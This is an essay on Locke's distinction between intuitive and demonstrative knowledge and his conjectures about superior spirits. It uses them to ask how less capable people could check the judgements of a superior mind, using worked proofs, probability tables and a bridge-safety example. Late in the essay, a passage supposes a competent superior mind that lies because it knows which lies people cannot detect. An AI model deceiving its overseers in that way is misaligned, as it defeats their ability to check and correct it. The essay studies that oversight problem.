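# Could superior minds know far more than humans, and could humans check their judgements?

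## Knowing at a glance and knowing by steps

John Locke's *An Essay Concerning Humane Understanding, Volume 2* (electronic edition, 2004), part of a work that first appeared at the end of 1689, divides human knowledge into what the mind sees immediately and what it reaches only through intermediate steps. Locke, an English philosopher, guessed that angels see immediately thousands of things that people grope after in the dark. The division matters to anyone who takes advice from a more capable mind, because one mind can explain its steps to another, but it is much less clear that it can share what it sees immediately.

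A superior mind, in this report, is any mind or system that reaches true judgements which unaided people cannot reach, or reach only far more slowly. The checker is the less capable party who must decide whether to accept such a judgement. For example, a superior mind might examine the drawings of a busy road bridge and state that the bridge will fail within a year, though the city's engineers have studied the same drawings and found nothing wrong. Closing the bridge would be expensive, and leaving it open might kill people. The engineers are the checkers here. Whether they can see for themselves that the bridge is unsafe depends on what kind of knowing produced the judgement and how much of that knowledge a person can hold in mind.

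### Intuitive and demonstrative knowledge

Locke takes knowledge to be the perception that two ideas agree or disagree. Sometimes the mind perceives this directly, without the help of any other idea, as when it sees that white is not black, that a circle is not a triangle, or that three is more than two. He calls this intuitive knowledge and compares it to the eye's perception of light. Such knowledge takes no effort and leaves no room for doubt, and he thinks all other certainty depends on it.

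Often, though, the mind cannot compare two ideas directly, and it has to look for a third that it can compare with each of them. Locke gives the example of a man who cannot put two houses side by side, but finds that they are the same length by measuring each with a yard. The yard serves as what Locke calls an intermediate idea. Demonstrative knowledge is knowledge through a chain of such ideas, and Locke requires every link in the chain to be intuitive. (He also calls an intermediate idea a "proof", a word modern readers use for the whole chain.) If someone cannot see a link immediately, that link needs an intermediate idea of its own, and so on until they can see every link immediately.

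His example is the theorem that the three angles of any triangle add up to two right angles, or 180 degrees. Nobody can see this just by looking, because the angles are at separate corners and the mind cannot bring them together to compare them with two right angles. It has to find other angles that equal the three and that it can compare with two right angles.

Locke does not say which angles these are, but an old proof supplies them. Proclus, in *The Commentaries of Proclus on the First Book of Euclid's Elements*, written in the fifth century, reports it on the word of Eudemus, a follower of Aristotle, who credited it to the Pythagoreans. Take a triangle with A at the top and B and C at the ends of the base. Through A draw a straight line parallel to BC, and mark a point D on it on B's side and a point E on C's side. The new line makes two new angles at A: DAB, between the line and the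 side AB, and EAC, between the line and the side AC. Then:

1. DAB equals ABC, the triangle's angle at B, because AB crosses two parallel lines and these are the alternate angles.
2. EAC equals ACB, the triangle's angle at C, for the same reason.
3. BAC, the triangle's angle at A, already lies between the two new angles.
4. DAB, BAC and EAC together fill one side of the straight line DE, so they make two right angles.

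Hence ABC + BAC + ACB = DAB + BAC + EAC = 180°.

The angles DAB and EAC serve as intermediate ideas for the corners of the triangle, as the yard did for the houses. Each numbered line is easy to grasp at a glance, but no single line shows the theorem. Only someone who holds all four in mind together knows it.

The links in this proof have proofs of their own. Euclid, in Thomas Heath's edition of *Elements of Geometry, Book I, Proposition 32* (1908), uses a slightly different figure, with the base extended past C and the parallel drawn through C, and cites an earlier proposition for drawing the parallel, for the equal angles and for the angles along a straight line. According to the mathematics website Mathlair, the proposition about alternate angles is the first in Euclid to require his postulate about parallel lines, which he assumes without proof. Cut-the-Knot's *Angles in Triangle Add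 to 180°* lists the triangle theorem itself among the many statements equivalent to that postulate. The postulate does not hold on every surface. On a globe, for example, the equator and two meridians a quarter-turn apart enclose a triangle with three right angles. Somebody who sees at a glance that the alternate angles are equal is therefore assuming that space is flat. This seems to be a warning about how to use Locke's rule more than a refutation of him. People who follow the rule keep going down until they reach something evident, and what they reach may be an assumption that only looks evident.

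Locke himself worried more about the length of the chain. He grants that a demonstration gives certainty, but compares it to a face reflected from one mirror to another, growing a little dimmer each time. The mind must remember every link exactly and be sure that it has left none out, so people often mistake falsehoods for demonstrations in long deductions. Suppose, for illustration, that a reader misjudges one step in a hundred, independently each time. The reader would get through a four-step proof without error about 96 times in 100, but through a hundred-step proof only about 37 times in 100.

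### Finding a proof and following one

The hard part of the triangle proof was thinking of the line through A. Nothing in the triangle suggests it, and once it is drawn the rest takes a minute. Locke calls the skill involved "sagacity", meaning quickness in finding the right intermediate ideas and applying them. He doubts that general principles can replace it. A clever man may know all the maxims of mathematics, such as that the whole equals all its parts, and study them indefinitely without ever arriving at the Pythagorean theorem.

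He distinguishes four degrees of reason. The highest is discovering truths, followed by setting them out in a clear order, perceiving how they connect, and drawing the right conclusion. His account of the same degrees in a mathematical demonstration is more useful for a checker. It separates four abilities: perceiving each link in someone else's demonstration, perceiving how the conclusion depends on all the links, making out the demonstration neatly for oneself, and finding the intermediate ideas in the first place. A student who accepts every line of a proof but cannot say why the theorem is true has perceived the links but not how the conclusion depends on them. An engineer who reads the superior mind's report on the bridge could easily do the same.

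Following a proof usually takes much less work than finding one, and computer scientists have since built a formal theory on the difference. A reader also needs to follow only one proof, even when there are several to find. Proclus gives the Pythagorean construction, discusses Euclid's, and adds one of his own that starts from a point inside the base, and following any one of them is enough.

But the difference can mislead in both directions, and Locke gives an example of each. Before the discovery of algebra, he writes, people were amazed by some of the ancient mathematicians' demonstrations and could hardly help thinking that finding them was "something more than human". They could read the demonstrations, but the skill needed to find them seemed superhuman. Locke's remark implies that algebra, a better instrument, took much of the wonder away. His other example is Isaac Newton, whose chain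 of intermediate ideas, he says, is beyond most readers' comprehension, so having the steps in print did them little good. Even Newton did not keep the whole chain in view. Most of the time he too relied on a record, his own memory of having once seen the connection, to know that a proposition in his book was true. Locke had earlier placed this sort of assurance somewhere between opinion and knowledge, but he decided that it counts as knowledge.

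### Four ways to check a judgement

A checker can derive the judgement independently, as a diner might add up the bill without looking at the waiter's total. This has the great advantage of not relying on the source, but it requires the ability that the checker lacks. It can still work where the superior mind is only faster, or where hearing the answer makes it easier to find. Once the engineers know that something is wrong with the bridge, for example, they may look in places they had skipped.

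The checker can also follow the steps that the source offers. Locke's example is a country gentlewoman, just over a fever, who hears that the wind is south-west and the clouds threaten rain. She sees at once how rain leads to a wetting, the wetting to a cold, the cold to a relapse and the relapse to a danger of death, so she stays at home or dresses warmly. She only had to recognise each connection when somebody put it to her, and may not have been able to forecast the weather herself. Because her links are only probable, Locke would call the result judgement and reserve "knowledge" for chains of certain links. The method works as long as each step is small enough for the checker to follow.

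Testing the consequences requires even less understanding. If a mechanic says that a car will not start because its battery is dead, the owner can put in a charged battery and turn the key. Locke thought that people mostly have no better way to learn about material things. Contemplating gold's yellowness and weight will not show anyone whether it is malleable, so one has to hammer a piece. He was equally plain that the trial gives certainty only about the piece hammered. A judgement can also pass a test and be wrong. The car's real fault may have been a loose cable, which the owner tightened while changing the battery. In the case of the bridge, nobody wants to test the judgement by waiting a year, so testing helps only if the judgement has consequences that show up earlier. If it implies that a certain joint already bends too far, measuring the joint with a gauge will settle that point by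 the afternoon.

Finally, the checker can rely on the source's track record, the share of its past judgements that proved right, counting only those since settled. A family that has found the local forecast right nine times in ten takes umbrellas when it predicts rain, without knowing how forecasters work. Locke was wary of anything like this. He says that if he accepted the triangle theorem only because tradition said it had been revealed, he would never be as certain of it as if he had compared the angles himself. He also complains of people who appeal to the eminence of learned men to silence an opponent. But a counted record is better than eminence, and it fits what he calls judgement, which rests on connections that a person has observed to be "frequent and usual". Of the four methods, only this one requires no grasp of the subject, so it is the most widely available and the easiest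 to misuse.

### Angels, and Descartes's advice

Four centuries before Locke, Thomas Aquinas described minds that don't need steps. In *Whether an angel's knowledge is discursive*, an article of his *Summa Theologiae*, he argues that humans move from one known thing to another because their intellectual light is weak, whereas angels, in the truths they know naturally, immediately see everything that anyone could reason out from them. The man who pores over the maxims of mathematics and gets nowhere has the same principles in front of him as an angel does. In *The Knowledge of Angels*, from his disputed questions on truth, Aquinas makes the contrast more exact. To know one thing *in* another is to grasp both in a single act, as when someone sees a stone in a mirror. To know one thing *from* another is to turn first to one and then to the other, as people do when they go from premises to conclusions.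 Only the second is reasoning. Humans know first principles without reasoning, and angels know everything they know naturally in the same way.

Later works in this tradition describe how angels differ in intelligence. *Angelic Nature And Knowledge* says that higher angels have fewer and richer ideas, much as a sage grasps a whole branch of knowledge through a few principles. *Angelic Interiority* (Casey, 1989) points out that for Aquinas no two angels are of the same kind, so their intelligence differs in kind as well as degree.

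Aquinas's angels are a carefully worked-out conception of a mind that knows at a glance, but they are no evidence that such minds exist, because he reasoned from a theological ordering of creatures. He allows that an angel can know a syllogism, though it does not learn anything from it. A mind of that sort might therefore be able to write out steps that it never needed. Aquinas also holds that an angel cannot reason its way to what lies beyond its natural knowledge and has to receive it by revelation, whereas humans can reason from what they know to what they do not.

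In *Rules for the Direction of the Mind* (1954 translation), Descartes argues that a human being can get closer to that condition by practice, up to a point. In Rule VII he supposes that he has learnt how a magnitude A relates to B, B to C, C to D and D to E. He does not yet see how A relates to E, and he cannot work it out unless he remembers all four relations. His remedy is to run through them again and again, without a break, until he passes from first to last so quickly that he leaves hardly anything to memory and seems to see the whole at once. In Rule XI he says that this exercise brings greater certainty and increases the mind's capacity.

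Rule XI also illustrates how little the length of a problem may have to do with its difficulty. In the series 3, 6, 12, 24, 48, each term is the same multiple of the one before. Finding the two missing terms between 3 and 24 is awkward because neither can be found without the other. Finding the three between 3 and 48 is easier, although there are more of them, because one can find the middle term first (12 is to 3 as 48 is to 12) and then the term on either side of it. Descartes says that someone used to reflecting on how terms depend on one another recognises at once where the difficulty lies and what the simplest method is.

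The triangle theorem lends some support to his advice. Proclus asks the reader to imagine a straight line with an upright at each end, and then to let the uprights lean towards each other until they meet. The new angle at the top gains whatever the two right angles at the base lose, so the total stays at two right angles. Someone who pictures this comes very near to seeing the theorem whole. But it is hard to say whether that is a true glance or just a fast chain of steps, because the claim that the top gains exactly what the base loses restates the fact about parallel lines in terms of motion. Going through the chain fluently also doesn't guarantee that its links are sound. Descartes warns that the least oversight breaks the chain and makes the conclusion uncertain, and someone who repeats a chain with a bad link ten times may only get used to the mistake without noticing it.

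Practice of this kind works on five magnitudes, but it would not have got most of Newton's readers through his book. The engineers at the bridge may face a chain of reasoning longer than either. They would first need to know whether a superior mind has only reached truths that people could reach in time, but sooner, or has reached some that no chain of human-sized steps leads to. They would also need to know whether it could show them what it sees and, if it could not, whether they could check its judgement anyway.

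## Locke's superior spirits and what they would know

Locke's remarks about minds above the human are scattered through a book on human understanding, and they credit such minds with several different advantages. It helps to consider these separately, because a person could fairly easily check the judgements that come from some of them but could hardly check those that come from others.

The purpose of Locke's *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* partly explains why it discusses spirits. Locke says the book began when five or six friends met in his rooms to discuss another subject and soon got stuck. He proposed that they first find out which subjects their understandings were fit to deal with. Anyone who sets out to mark the limits of human knowledge will probably wonder what lies beyond them. Yolton (2018) goes further in *The Two Intellectual Worlds of John Locke*, arguing that Locke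 saw human understanding as one part of a larger whole that includes angels, spirits and God, and that Locke's account of what it is to be human is profoundly religious. Spirits appear in Locke's chapters on memory, substances, the extent of knowledge and reason, which supports Yolton's reading. But Locke apologises for one of his guesses about them as a wild fancy, and his rules for human knowledge don't seem to depend on their existence.

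### One glance and slow steps

The fullest passage is in book IV, chapter iii, section 6 (IV.iii.6), where Locke argues that human knowledge does not extend even as far as human ideas. People have the ideas of a square, a circle and equality, yet they may never find a circle equal to a square and know for certain that it is. They also have the ideas of matter and thinking, yet they may never know whether a purely material thing can think. God may have given some suitably arranged matter the power to think, or may have joined a separate, immaterial thinking substance to it, and people cannot tell which. Locke finds the first possibility not much harder to conceive than the second.

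Locke then warns against accepting a view because its opposite is hard to conceive, when both are equally hard. Some people cannot conceive how matter could think, so they conclude that the soul is immaterial. Others cannot conceive how anything could exist without taking up space, so they conclude that everything is material. Locke says that everything that exists has something in it that baffles people.

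Locke then turns to other spirits, who know the inward constitution of things, and asks how far they must exceed us in knowledge. He adds that they may have a "larger comprehension", which would let them see the connection of very many ideas "at one glance" and readily supply them with the intermediate proofs. People find these proofs "by single and slow steps", and often forget one before they have found the next.

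Editors bracket these lines and the warning before them as a later addition, which Locke most likely made for the fourth edition of 1700. By then he had publicly disputed with Bishop Stillingfleet, who had attacked parts of the *Essay*. Locke may well have been thinking of opponents who believed that reason could settle what the soul is.

Humans eventually settled Locke's example of the circle and the square themselves, by slow steps. In 1882 the mathematician Ferdinand von Lindemann proved that nobody can construct a square equal in area to a given circle with ruler and compass. People had looked for this construction since antiquity, but a superior spirit could not have found it either, because it does not exist. People's failure to answer a question is therefore weak evidence that a better mind would have the answer they were hoping for.

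### What each advantage would add

Locke compares knowing a thing's inward constitution to knowing the springs and wheels of the great clock at Strasbourg. A countryman only sees the clock's hand move and hears it strike, and Locke thinks that people know gold, hemlock and their own bodies only in this way. They can observe that gold is yellow, heavy and malleable, and that it melts, but they cannot see the arrangement of minute parts that produces these properties. If people could see such arrangements, they would know without a trial that hemlock kills and opium brings sleep, just as a watchmaker knows that a scrap of paper on the balance will stop a watch. Locke says that spirits may have as clear an idea of the constitution of bodies as people have of a triangle, and may see how all the properties of bodies follow from it.

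A mind with this advantage would be fairly easy to test. The countryman who cannot follow the watchmaker's reasons can still lay the paper on the balance and see whether the watch stops. If a superior mind knew the inner state of every bolt in the bridge, it could name one that would snap under a certain load, and the engineers could remove that bolt and test it in a press.

On Locke's own principles, though, even a spirit with a perfect view of gold's particles could not work out from them alone that gold looks yellow. Locke finds no conceivable connection between the motion of particles and the sensation of yellow, and he attributes the link to God's choice. The spirit would have to look at some gold, or learn its colour from someone who had.

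Locke also offers, with an apology, the "extravagant conjecture" that some spirits may be able to reshape their sense organs to suit whatever they want to examine. A man who could do that with his eyes could watch the particles moving in an animal's blood and then, when he pleased, see the whole animal normally. But Locke says that sharper senses alone would not do a person much good. Someone whose eyes were always a hundred thousand times keener than the best microscope could study the fine structure of a clock spring, but might not be able to see the whole dial and tell the time.

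Locke also doubted whether such a man could talk to other people about colours, because everything would look so different to him. This is a more serious problem for a checker than the length of a proof. Locke holds that no definition can give someone the idea of a colour, and that the only sure way is to show them something of that colour. He later says much the same about revelation and a sixth sense. If a judgement rests on a sense the checker lacks, the checker cannot follow its first step, however patiently the other mind explains it. Sometimes the checker can test the conclusion with an instrument instead. A cook who cannot tell red from brown has to take a friend's word that the meat has changed colour, but he can use a thermometer to check whether it is cooked.

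The "larger comprehension" of IV.iii.6 means holding more ideas and connections in view at once, which requires no new senses. Someone who has reached page nine of a contract has usually forgotten the exact wording of page two, and so may not notice that the two pages conflict. A mind that had both pages in view would notice immediately. The ready supply of intermediate ideas, which amounts to a very high degree of Locke's sagacity, would also let that mind think straight away of the clause on page five that resolves the conflict. A spirit superior only in these two ways would be working with ideas that people already have. It could explain itself in ordinary words, and a lawyer could check its judgement by laying the three pages side by side.

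In his chapter on memory, Locke names two defects of human memory. People lose some ideas altogether, and they are slow to recall others. He had heard that Blaise Pascal, the French mathematician, forgot nothing he had done, read or thought in his rational years until illness damaged his memory. Yet even Pascal had his ideas one after another. Locke supposes that some angels can keep all their past knowledge constantly before them, "as in one picture".

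A doctor who had practised for thirty years could, with Pascal's memory, recall any patient she thought to look for. With an angel's memory, she would see that today's rash matches one from her second year without having thought to look. She also would not need to rely, as Newton did, on remembering that she had once seen something to be true, because she would still be seeing it. Another doctor could check her claim about the rash by getting out the old file.

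In his chapter on reason (IV.xvii.14), Locke makes his boldest guess, that angels immediately see thousands of things hidden from people. He says "the spirits of just men made perfect" will have the same ability in a future state. A person checking such a mind's judgements could get little help from it if it had no steps of reasoning to show.

This fits with *Locke, providence, and the limits of natural philosophy*, in which Rossiter (2014) argues that, for Locke, God limited human capacities on purpose, to check people's pride and make them seek perfection in him. On this reading, people will have a true science of bodies only in that future state. If so, Locke thought people lack this kind of knowledge because of their present condition, not because a human mind could never have it.

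Locke returned to angels in *The Conduct of the Understanding*, which his executors published in 1706, two years after his death. He worried that people often reason correctly from some of the relevant considerations but go wrong because they have missed the rest. An angel, he suggests, might have a complete view of the things it considers and grasp all their relations in an instant. Completeness is a separate advantage from speed or a good memory. A jury can follow every inference the lawyers present and still convict an innocent man because nobody called the one witness who saw him elsewhere. Checking the steps in an argument does little to reveal such an omission.

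Locke knew that he had drawn up these advantages by enlarging human abilities. He thought people could form their idea of a spirit only by taking the operations they find in their own minds and supposing more of them. His list therefore probably omits any advantage with no human counterpart. It also leaves open whether such minds differ from ours only in degree, a question Leibniz took up in his reply to Locke.

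### Why people lose long chains

Locke's image of the mirrors suggests that a long proof is hard to hold in memory. He says that some demonstrations are too long for people who cannot keep so many particulars in their heads, and that even those who can master them sometimes have to go over them more than once before they are certain.

Simple arithmetic shows how much a second reading might achieve. If a reader gets each step right with probability *p*, and mistakes at different steps are independent, the probability that all *n* steps are right is *p*ⁿ.

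| Mistakes | 10 steps all sound | 100 steps all sound | 1,000 steps all sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step in 100 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.00004 |
| 1 step in 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| 1 step in 10,000 | 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

If each step is 99 per cent reliable, a chain of ten steps is quite safe, but a chain of a hundred is not. If the reader reviews the chain and removes nine mistakes in every ten, the error rate falls from one step in a hundred to one in a thousand, and the chance that all hundred steps are sound rises to 0.90. A second, equally good review would raise it to 0.99. Each review of this quality therefore lets the reader manage a chain about ten times as long with the same confidence.

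Real reviews are likely to do worse, because people tend to repeat their own mistakes. Suppose that half of the reader's errors come from carelessness, and a review catches nine in ten of those, while the other half come from a misunderstanding that the reader repeats every time. The review then leaves 0.55 errors per hundred steps, and the chance that a hundred-step chain is sound rises only to about 0.58. Further reviews by the same person can never bring it much above 0.6, so a reader with different blind spots would help more than yet another review by the first.

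The calculation also does not measure whether the conclusion is true, since a chain with a bad step may still reach a true conclusion, and one whose written steps are all sound may be missing a step it needs.

The same arithmetic gives a rough idea of how much an advantage in comprehension might matter. A mind that misjudged one step in a million could go through about 105,000 steps and still have a 90 per cent chance of making no mistake. At a minute a step, a person would need about 1,750 hours to read them, which is most of a working year. If that person misjudged one step in a thousand, they would almost certainly make a mistake before the end, even if any single step were easy to check.

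A spirit that saw the whole chain of reasoning at once might still make mistakes, because seeing all the links together would not necessarily expose a hidden assumption, such as the one about flat space in the triangle proof. Locke would probably disagree, since he blames mistakes on forgetting or leaving out steps.

### What algebra changed

Locke's remark that the ancient proofs seemed more than human until people had algebra shows what a tool can do. An example that is not Locke's is that multiplying any four consecutive whole numbers together and adding 1 always gives a perfect square. For instance, 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 is 360, and 361 is 19 × 19. Somebody who could immediately give the square root, whichever four numbers a friend picked, would seem to have a strange gift.

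Algebra lets anyone do it. Call the first number *n*. Then:

1. The first and last numbers multiply to *n*(*n* + 3), which is *n*² + 3*n*.
2. The middle two multiply to (*n* + 1)(*n* + 2), which is *n*² + 3*n* + 2.
3. Call the first of these products *m*. The second is then *m* + 2.
4. The whole calculation is *m*(*m* + 2) + 1, which is *m*² + 2*m* + 1, or (*m* + 1)².

So the square root is always one more than the product of the first and last numbers. When the numbers are 3, 4, 5 and 6, that product is 18 and the root is 19. In Locke's sense, *m* is the intermediate idea, and thinking of it takes some sagacity. But a student who doesn't think of it can multiply everything out, compare the result with the square of *n*² + 3*n* + 1, and reach the same conclusion by routine.

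Locke explains well why written symbols help people reason. He says they keep a record of how far the mind has got, so that it can go on without confusion and see the result of all its reasoning in one view at the end. They do not make it any better at perceiving that two numbers are equal. Pen and paper therefore give people a small share of the comprehension that he attributes to spirits. He also says that people who don't know algebra cannot imagine what it can do, and that nobody can easily tell what other aids people may yet find.

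A checker's astonishment is therefore a poor measure of how far another mind surpasses human minds, because the other mind may only have a method that the checker could learn in a month. If the superior mind at the bridge has found a better way to calculate stresses, the engineers might do well to ask for the method before asking for its reasons in this case. They could then try the method on bridges whose condition they already know. This would not work if the judgement depended on a sense the engineers lack, because a method like algebra helps people connect ideas they already have but doesn't give them new ones.

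### Would an angel need the steps?

Locke's guess that angels know by intuition what people have to prove is hard to reconcile with his account of proof. One of his examples of things people cannot compare directly is a pair of triangles, only one of which has an obtuse angle. The triangles have equal bases and lie between the same parallel lines, so their areas are equal. But nobody can see this by laying one on top of the other, because their shapes do not match.

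How well the triangles' shapes match depends only on the triangles, so they would match no better for an angel. Locke also says that an intuitive truth needs no proof and cannot have one. If steps are needed because of how the two ideas are related, every mind should need them, and an angel would have to go through the proof like everyone else, only faster.

The best reply distinguishes what a truth depends on from how a mind takes it in. The triangle theorem depends on facts about parallel lines, whoever is thinking about it, but it doesn't follow that every mind has to consider those facts one by one. Most people see at a glance that a die shows three dots but have to count eleven dots scattered over a page, even though the number is equally definite in both cases. Somebody who could take in more at once might see eleven as other people see three, so the need to count comes at least partly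 from the person. Locke's wording allows for this, since he says the ideas "cannot by the mind be so put together" as to show whether they agree.

This reply suits IV.iii.6 very well, because the spirits in that passage still have intermediate proofs. They get them readily and see them together, much as Aquinas's angels see a conclusion in its premises in a single act. The reply suits IV.xvii.14 less well, because Locke says there that this kind of knowledge involves no reasoning. To defend that passage, one has to add that angels may have ideas that people lack and can compare some of them directly. A blind woman might work out from an instrument's readings that two pieces of cloth differ in colour, while her sighted brother just looks at them. But it is not obvious that they know the same truth, since he has an idea of colour and she has an idea of readings. The objection seems to show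 that Locke stated his boldest guess carelessly, but it does much less to undermine the idea that a mind could take in at once what people take in by stages.

A checker has some reason to hope the objection is partly right. If a provable truth has a proof no matter who knows it, then there is a chain of reasoning for the engineers to follow, even if the superior mind never used it. But somebody still has to find that chain and write it down, and a mind that sees conclusions at a glance may be bad at that. Similarly, most native English speakers know immediately that "a red big bus" sounds wrong, but very few can state the rule.

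### Are there any such spirits?

Locke thought that higher spirits probably exist. He argued by analogy, which he called the only help people have in matters their senses cannot reach. Below humans, he observed, creatures descend by very small steps. Some fish have wings, some birds live on the water, seals live both on land and at sea, and some animals seem to have about as much reason as some men. Since he saw no noticeable gaps in the scale below, he thought it likely that the scale continues upwards by equally gentle steps towards the infinite perfection of God. He added that there are probably far more kinds of creature above people than below them, because people are much further from God than from nothing.

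Locke claims only that this is probable. Elsewhere he says that people can learn about angels with certainty only through revelation, not through their natural faculties.

The argument is weak even as a probable one, because a series can rise by small steps and then stop. Locke compares the scale of creatures to a cone, whose width changes too gradually for anyone to see the difference between neighbouring points, but a cone stops widening at its base. The creatures below people could differ by the same small steps whether or not people were at the top, so they cannot show whether anything is above us. Locke also relies on the premise that God's wisdom and goodness, and the harmony of the universe, make it fitting for God to fill the range above people. Without this premise, his examples of seals and flying fish are no evidence for angels, and they add little once it is accepted.

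In 1859, Charles Darwin published another explanation for the small steps between species. According to his theory of evolution, species resemble one another because they descend from common ancestors. Seals, for example, have features of both land and sea animals because their ancestors were land mammals that took to the water. Resemblance through common descent gives no reason to expect beings superior to humans.

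Even without the scale, Locke has a good argument that superior minds are possible. He says that a blind man would reason badly if he denied that sight exists because he had no idea of it, and that a mole's blindness is no argument against an eagle's sharp sight. Somebody who denies that any mind could have better senses or faculties than people have is in the blind man's position. People also differ a great deal from one another. If Pascal's memory was anything like as good as Locke had heard, ordinary memory is far from the best possible, and it would be a strange coincidence if Pascal's were the best. These arguments make it hard to believe that human memory, attention and eyesight are as good as any mind could have, though they don't make it likely that angels exist.

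The support for Locke's conjectures is uneven, however. Microscopes have revealed things the naked eye cannot see, and some people do find proofs much faster than others. But Locke could point only to Pascal as an example of a mind that has everything it ever learned in view at once, and by Locke's own account Pascal lacked that ability. Locke had no example of intuitive knowledge of thousands of hidden truths, and he admitted that he was guessing "at things unknown".

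## Taking the word of a mind that knows more

When a mind sees something at a glance and has no steps to show, others have only its word to go on. Locke wrote about how to take God's word, though he gave no rules for taking an angel's. Like most Christians of his day, he believed God had told people things they could not have found out themselves. His advice on how firmly to believe such reports is his fullest account of how a lesser mind should learn from a greater one.

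### Locke's rules for revelation

Locke holds that no report can overrule what a person clearly knows. For instance, people see that one body cannot be in two distant places at once. If someone tells them that God has revealed otherwise, Locke thinks they should reject the claim, because they are surer about the body than they can ever be that the message came from God and that they have understood it.

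Most opinions are less secure. Locke thinks that if people have only probable grounds for a belief and God has told them the opposite, they should drop it, because the testimony comes from "one who cannot err, and will not deceive". He thinks they should also accept what God reveals about matters on which they have no evidence of their own, such as whether some angels once rebelled.

People still have to judge for themselves whether the message came from God and what it means. If they have only probable evidence on either point, Locke says, they should believe the message no more firmly than that evidence allows. *Locke's Natural and Religious Epistemology* (2020) argues that reason regulates every act of assent Locke describes in this way, including faith.

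A short calculation, which is not Locke's, shows how the rules fit together. Let *q* be the probability that a person would give the claim before hearing the report. Let *g* be the probability that the report is genuine, meaning that it comes from a source that cannot err or deceive and that the person has understood it. Suppose also that a spurious report would be just as likely to make the claim if it were false as if it were true. After the report, the probability of the claim is

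*q* / (*q* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *g*)).

If the claim is impossible, *q* is 0 and the result is 0, as long as there is any doubt about the report. If the report is certainly genuine, *g* is 1 and the result is 1 for any claim that was possible. These are Locke's rules about clear knowledge and probable opinion. Between these extremes, the result depends on both *q* and *g*. Somebody who is 90 per cent sure of the source and 90 per cent sure of the meaning has a *g* of about 0.81. A claim they had thought 40 per cent likely rises to 78 per cent, but one they had thought 5 per cent likely rises only to 22 per cent. So a person can be fairly sure that a source is good and still reasonably disbelieve what it says.

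Locke tells a story that shows the danger in this. A Dutch ambassador told the king of Siam that water in Holland sometimes got so hard in cold weather that it could hold up an elephant. The king answered that he had believed the ambassador's other strange stories because the man seemed sober and fair, but now he was sure the man was lying. The king had never seen ice, so his *q* was tiny, and he reached a false conclusion even though he reasoned quite well. A checker with narrow experience will tend to reject the reports that would teach them the most.

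### What words cannot carry

Locke's point that no definition can convey a colour applies even to what God reveals. He imagines creatures on Jupiter or Saturn with six senses, and supposes that God gives one man the ideas that belong to the sixth. The man could not convey those ideas to others in words. After his vision of heaven, St Paul could report only that it contained things no eye had seen and no ear had heard.

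This limits what a superior mind can explain more than what it can report, because people may understand a conclusion without understanding the grounds for it. Joy Milne, a Scottish nurse, noticed a change in her husband's smell years before doctors diagnosed his Parkinson's disease. Researchers in Edinburgh later gave her twelve worn T-shirts, six of them from people with the disease. She picked out all six and one of the others. Some months later, the man who had worn that shirt learned that he had Parkinson's too, so she had been right about all twelve. Someone tossing a coin for each shirt would do that about once in 4,096 attempts. The researchers could not smell what she smelled, but they knew what "this man has Parkinson's" meant and could check whether it was true.

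In the same way, the engineers at the bridge could test a superior mind that had a sense for metal fatigue that humans lack. Although they would never learn what it perceived, they could give it twelve steel bars, six of which they had secretly weakened, and see which ones it identified as weak.

### Angels of light

When Locke argued for preferring revelation to probable opinion, he took for granted that God knows the truth and tells it. With any other superior mind, people have to ask separately whether it is competent and whether it is honest.

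Locke came close to asking this himself in a chapter he added to the *Essay* in 1700, about people who feel certain that God has spoken to them. He accuses them of arguing in a circle, since they believe the message because it is a revelation and take it for a revelation because they believe it so strongly. The strength of the feeling proves nothing, as people with opposite opinions feel equally sure. The idea may also have come from some other spirit, such as Satan, who can pass for an angel of light.

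Locke therefore asks for something besides the conviction. The message should agree with reason or with scripture, or some outward sign should support it. Moses saw a bush burn without burning up, and God then turned Moses's rod into a serpent. Gideon had an angel in front of him and still asked for a sign. Locke writes that "reason must be our last judge and guide in everything." He means that people should use their reason to decide whether the message really comes from God and, if it does, believe it even if they cannot prove it for themselves.

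But signs like these are better evidence of power than of honesty. In the Book of Exodus, Pharaoh's magicians turn their rods into serpents too. Locke answered, in a discourse on miracles printed after his death, that Moses's serpent ate theirs and so showed the greater power. That answer works only for someone who already believes that God would not let a deceiver win. Likewise, if the superior mind at the bridge first calculates a hundred difficult stresses correctly, the engineers learn that it is competent but learn much less about whether it is telling the truth about the bridge.

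If a source is honest but sometimes mistaken, its word is still evidence, and the better its past judgements, the stronger the evidence. If it knows the truth but may be lying, its competence makes things worse. It will know which lies people can't detect, so its word alone is worth very little. However, Locke points out that a spirit not sent by God could still set ideas before a person in an order that showed the person how they were connected. The person would then know the conclusion, whatever the spirit's motives. A liar's proof is as good as anyone else's if the reader can follow every step. Computer scientists have since found ways to question a source without trusting it at all.

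### The mathematician's word

Locke finds trust in human experts harder to justify. One man follows the proof of a theorem about the angles of a triangle and knows that the theorem is true. Another has never studied the proof, but hears a mathematician of good reputation state the theorem and believes it. Locke says that he believes it because the mathematician does not usually affirm anything contrary to his knowledge or beyond it. This trust again depends on the speaker's honesty and competence, but in a human expert they are only probable.

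Locke says that in judging any testimony we should consider how many witnesses there are, how honest and skilful they are, what the author intended if the testimony comes from a book, whether the parts of the story fit together, and whether anyone contradicts it. But he soon warns that nothing is more dangerous than relying on other people's opinions. If the opinions of people we think well of were good grounds for belief, he says, men would have reason to be Protestants in England and Papists in Spain.

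He seems to be distinguishing a witness, who reports what he has observed, from someone who merely holds a view. The mathematician fits neither description, because he has worked through a proof rather than observed an event. His hearer could work through the proof too. A superior mind's judgement about the bridge is like the mathematician's word, except that the hearer may be unable to work through the reasoning himself.

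Locke also describes four kinds of argument that people use to win agreement. They cite eminent men, challenge an opponent to accept their proof or offer a better one, press him with the consequences of his own principles, or give proofs drawn from the foundations of knowledge or probability. He thinks only the last brings anyone closer to knowledge. The challenge to offer a better proof would be hard to resist if it came from a superior mind. The engineers could not give a better account of the bridge, and might not find any flaw in the one they had heard. Locke answers that a person's failure to know a better view does not make the opponent's view right.

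Locke adds that people would be foolish to give up their settled opinions as soon as they met an argument they could not answer. This is good advice for anyone dealing with a mind that argues much better than they do, because it might be able to produce an unanswerable argument for either side. But anyone who followed this advice too strictly would never learn anything from such a mind, and Locke is equally critical of people who cling to opinions they have never examined.

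People don't have to wait for proof before they act. Locke says that a man who will not eat until he has proof that the food will nourish him can only "sit still and perish". An expert's word can make it probable that a bridge is dangerous, and that may be reason enough to close it.

### Who can judge a physician?

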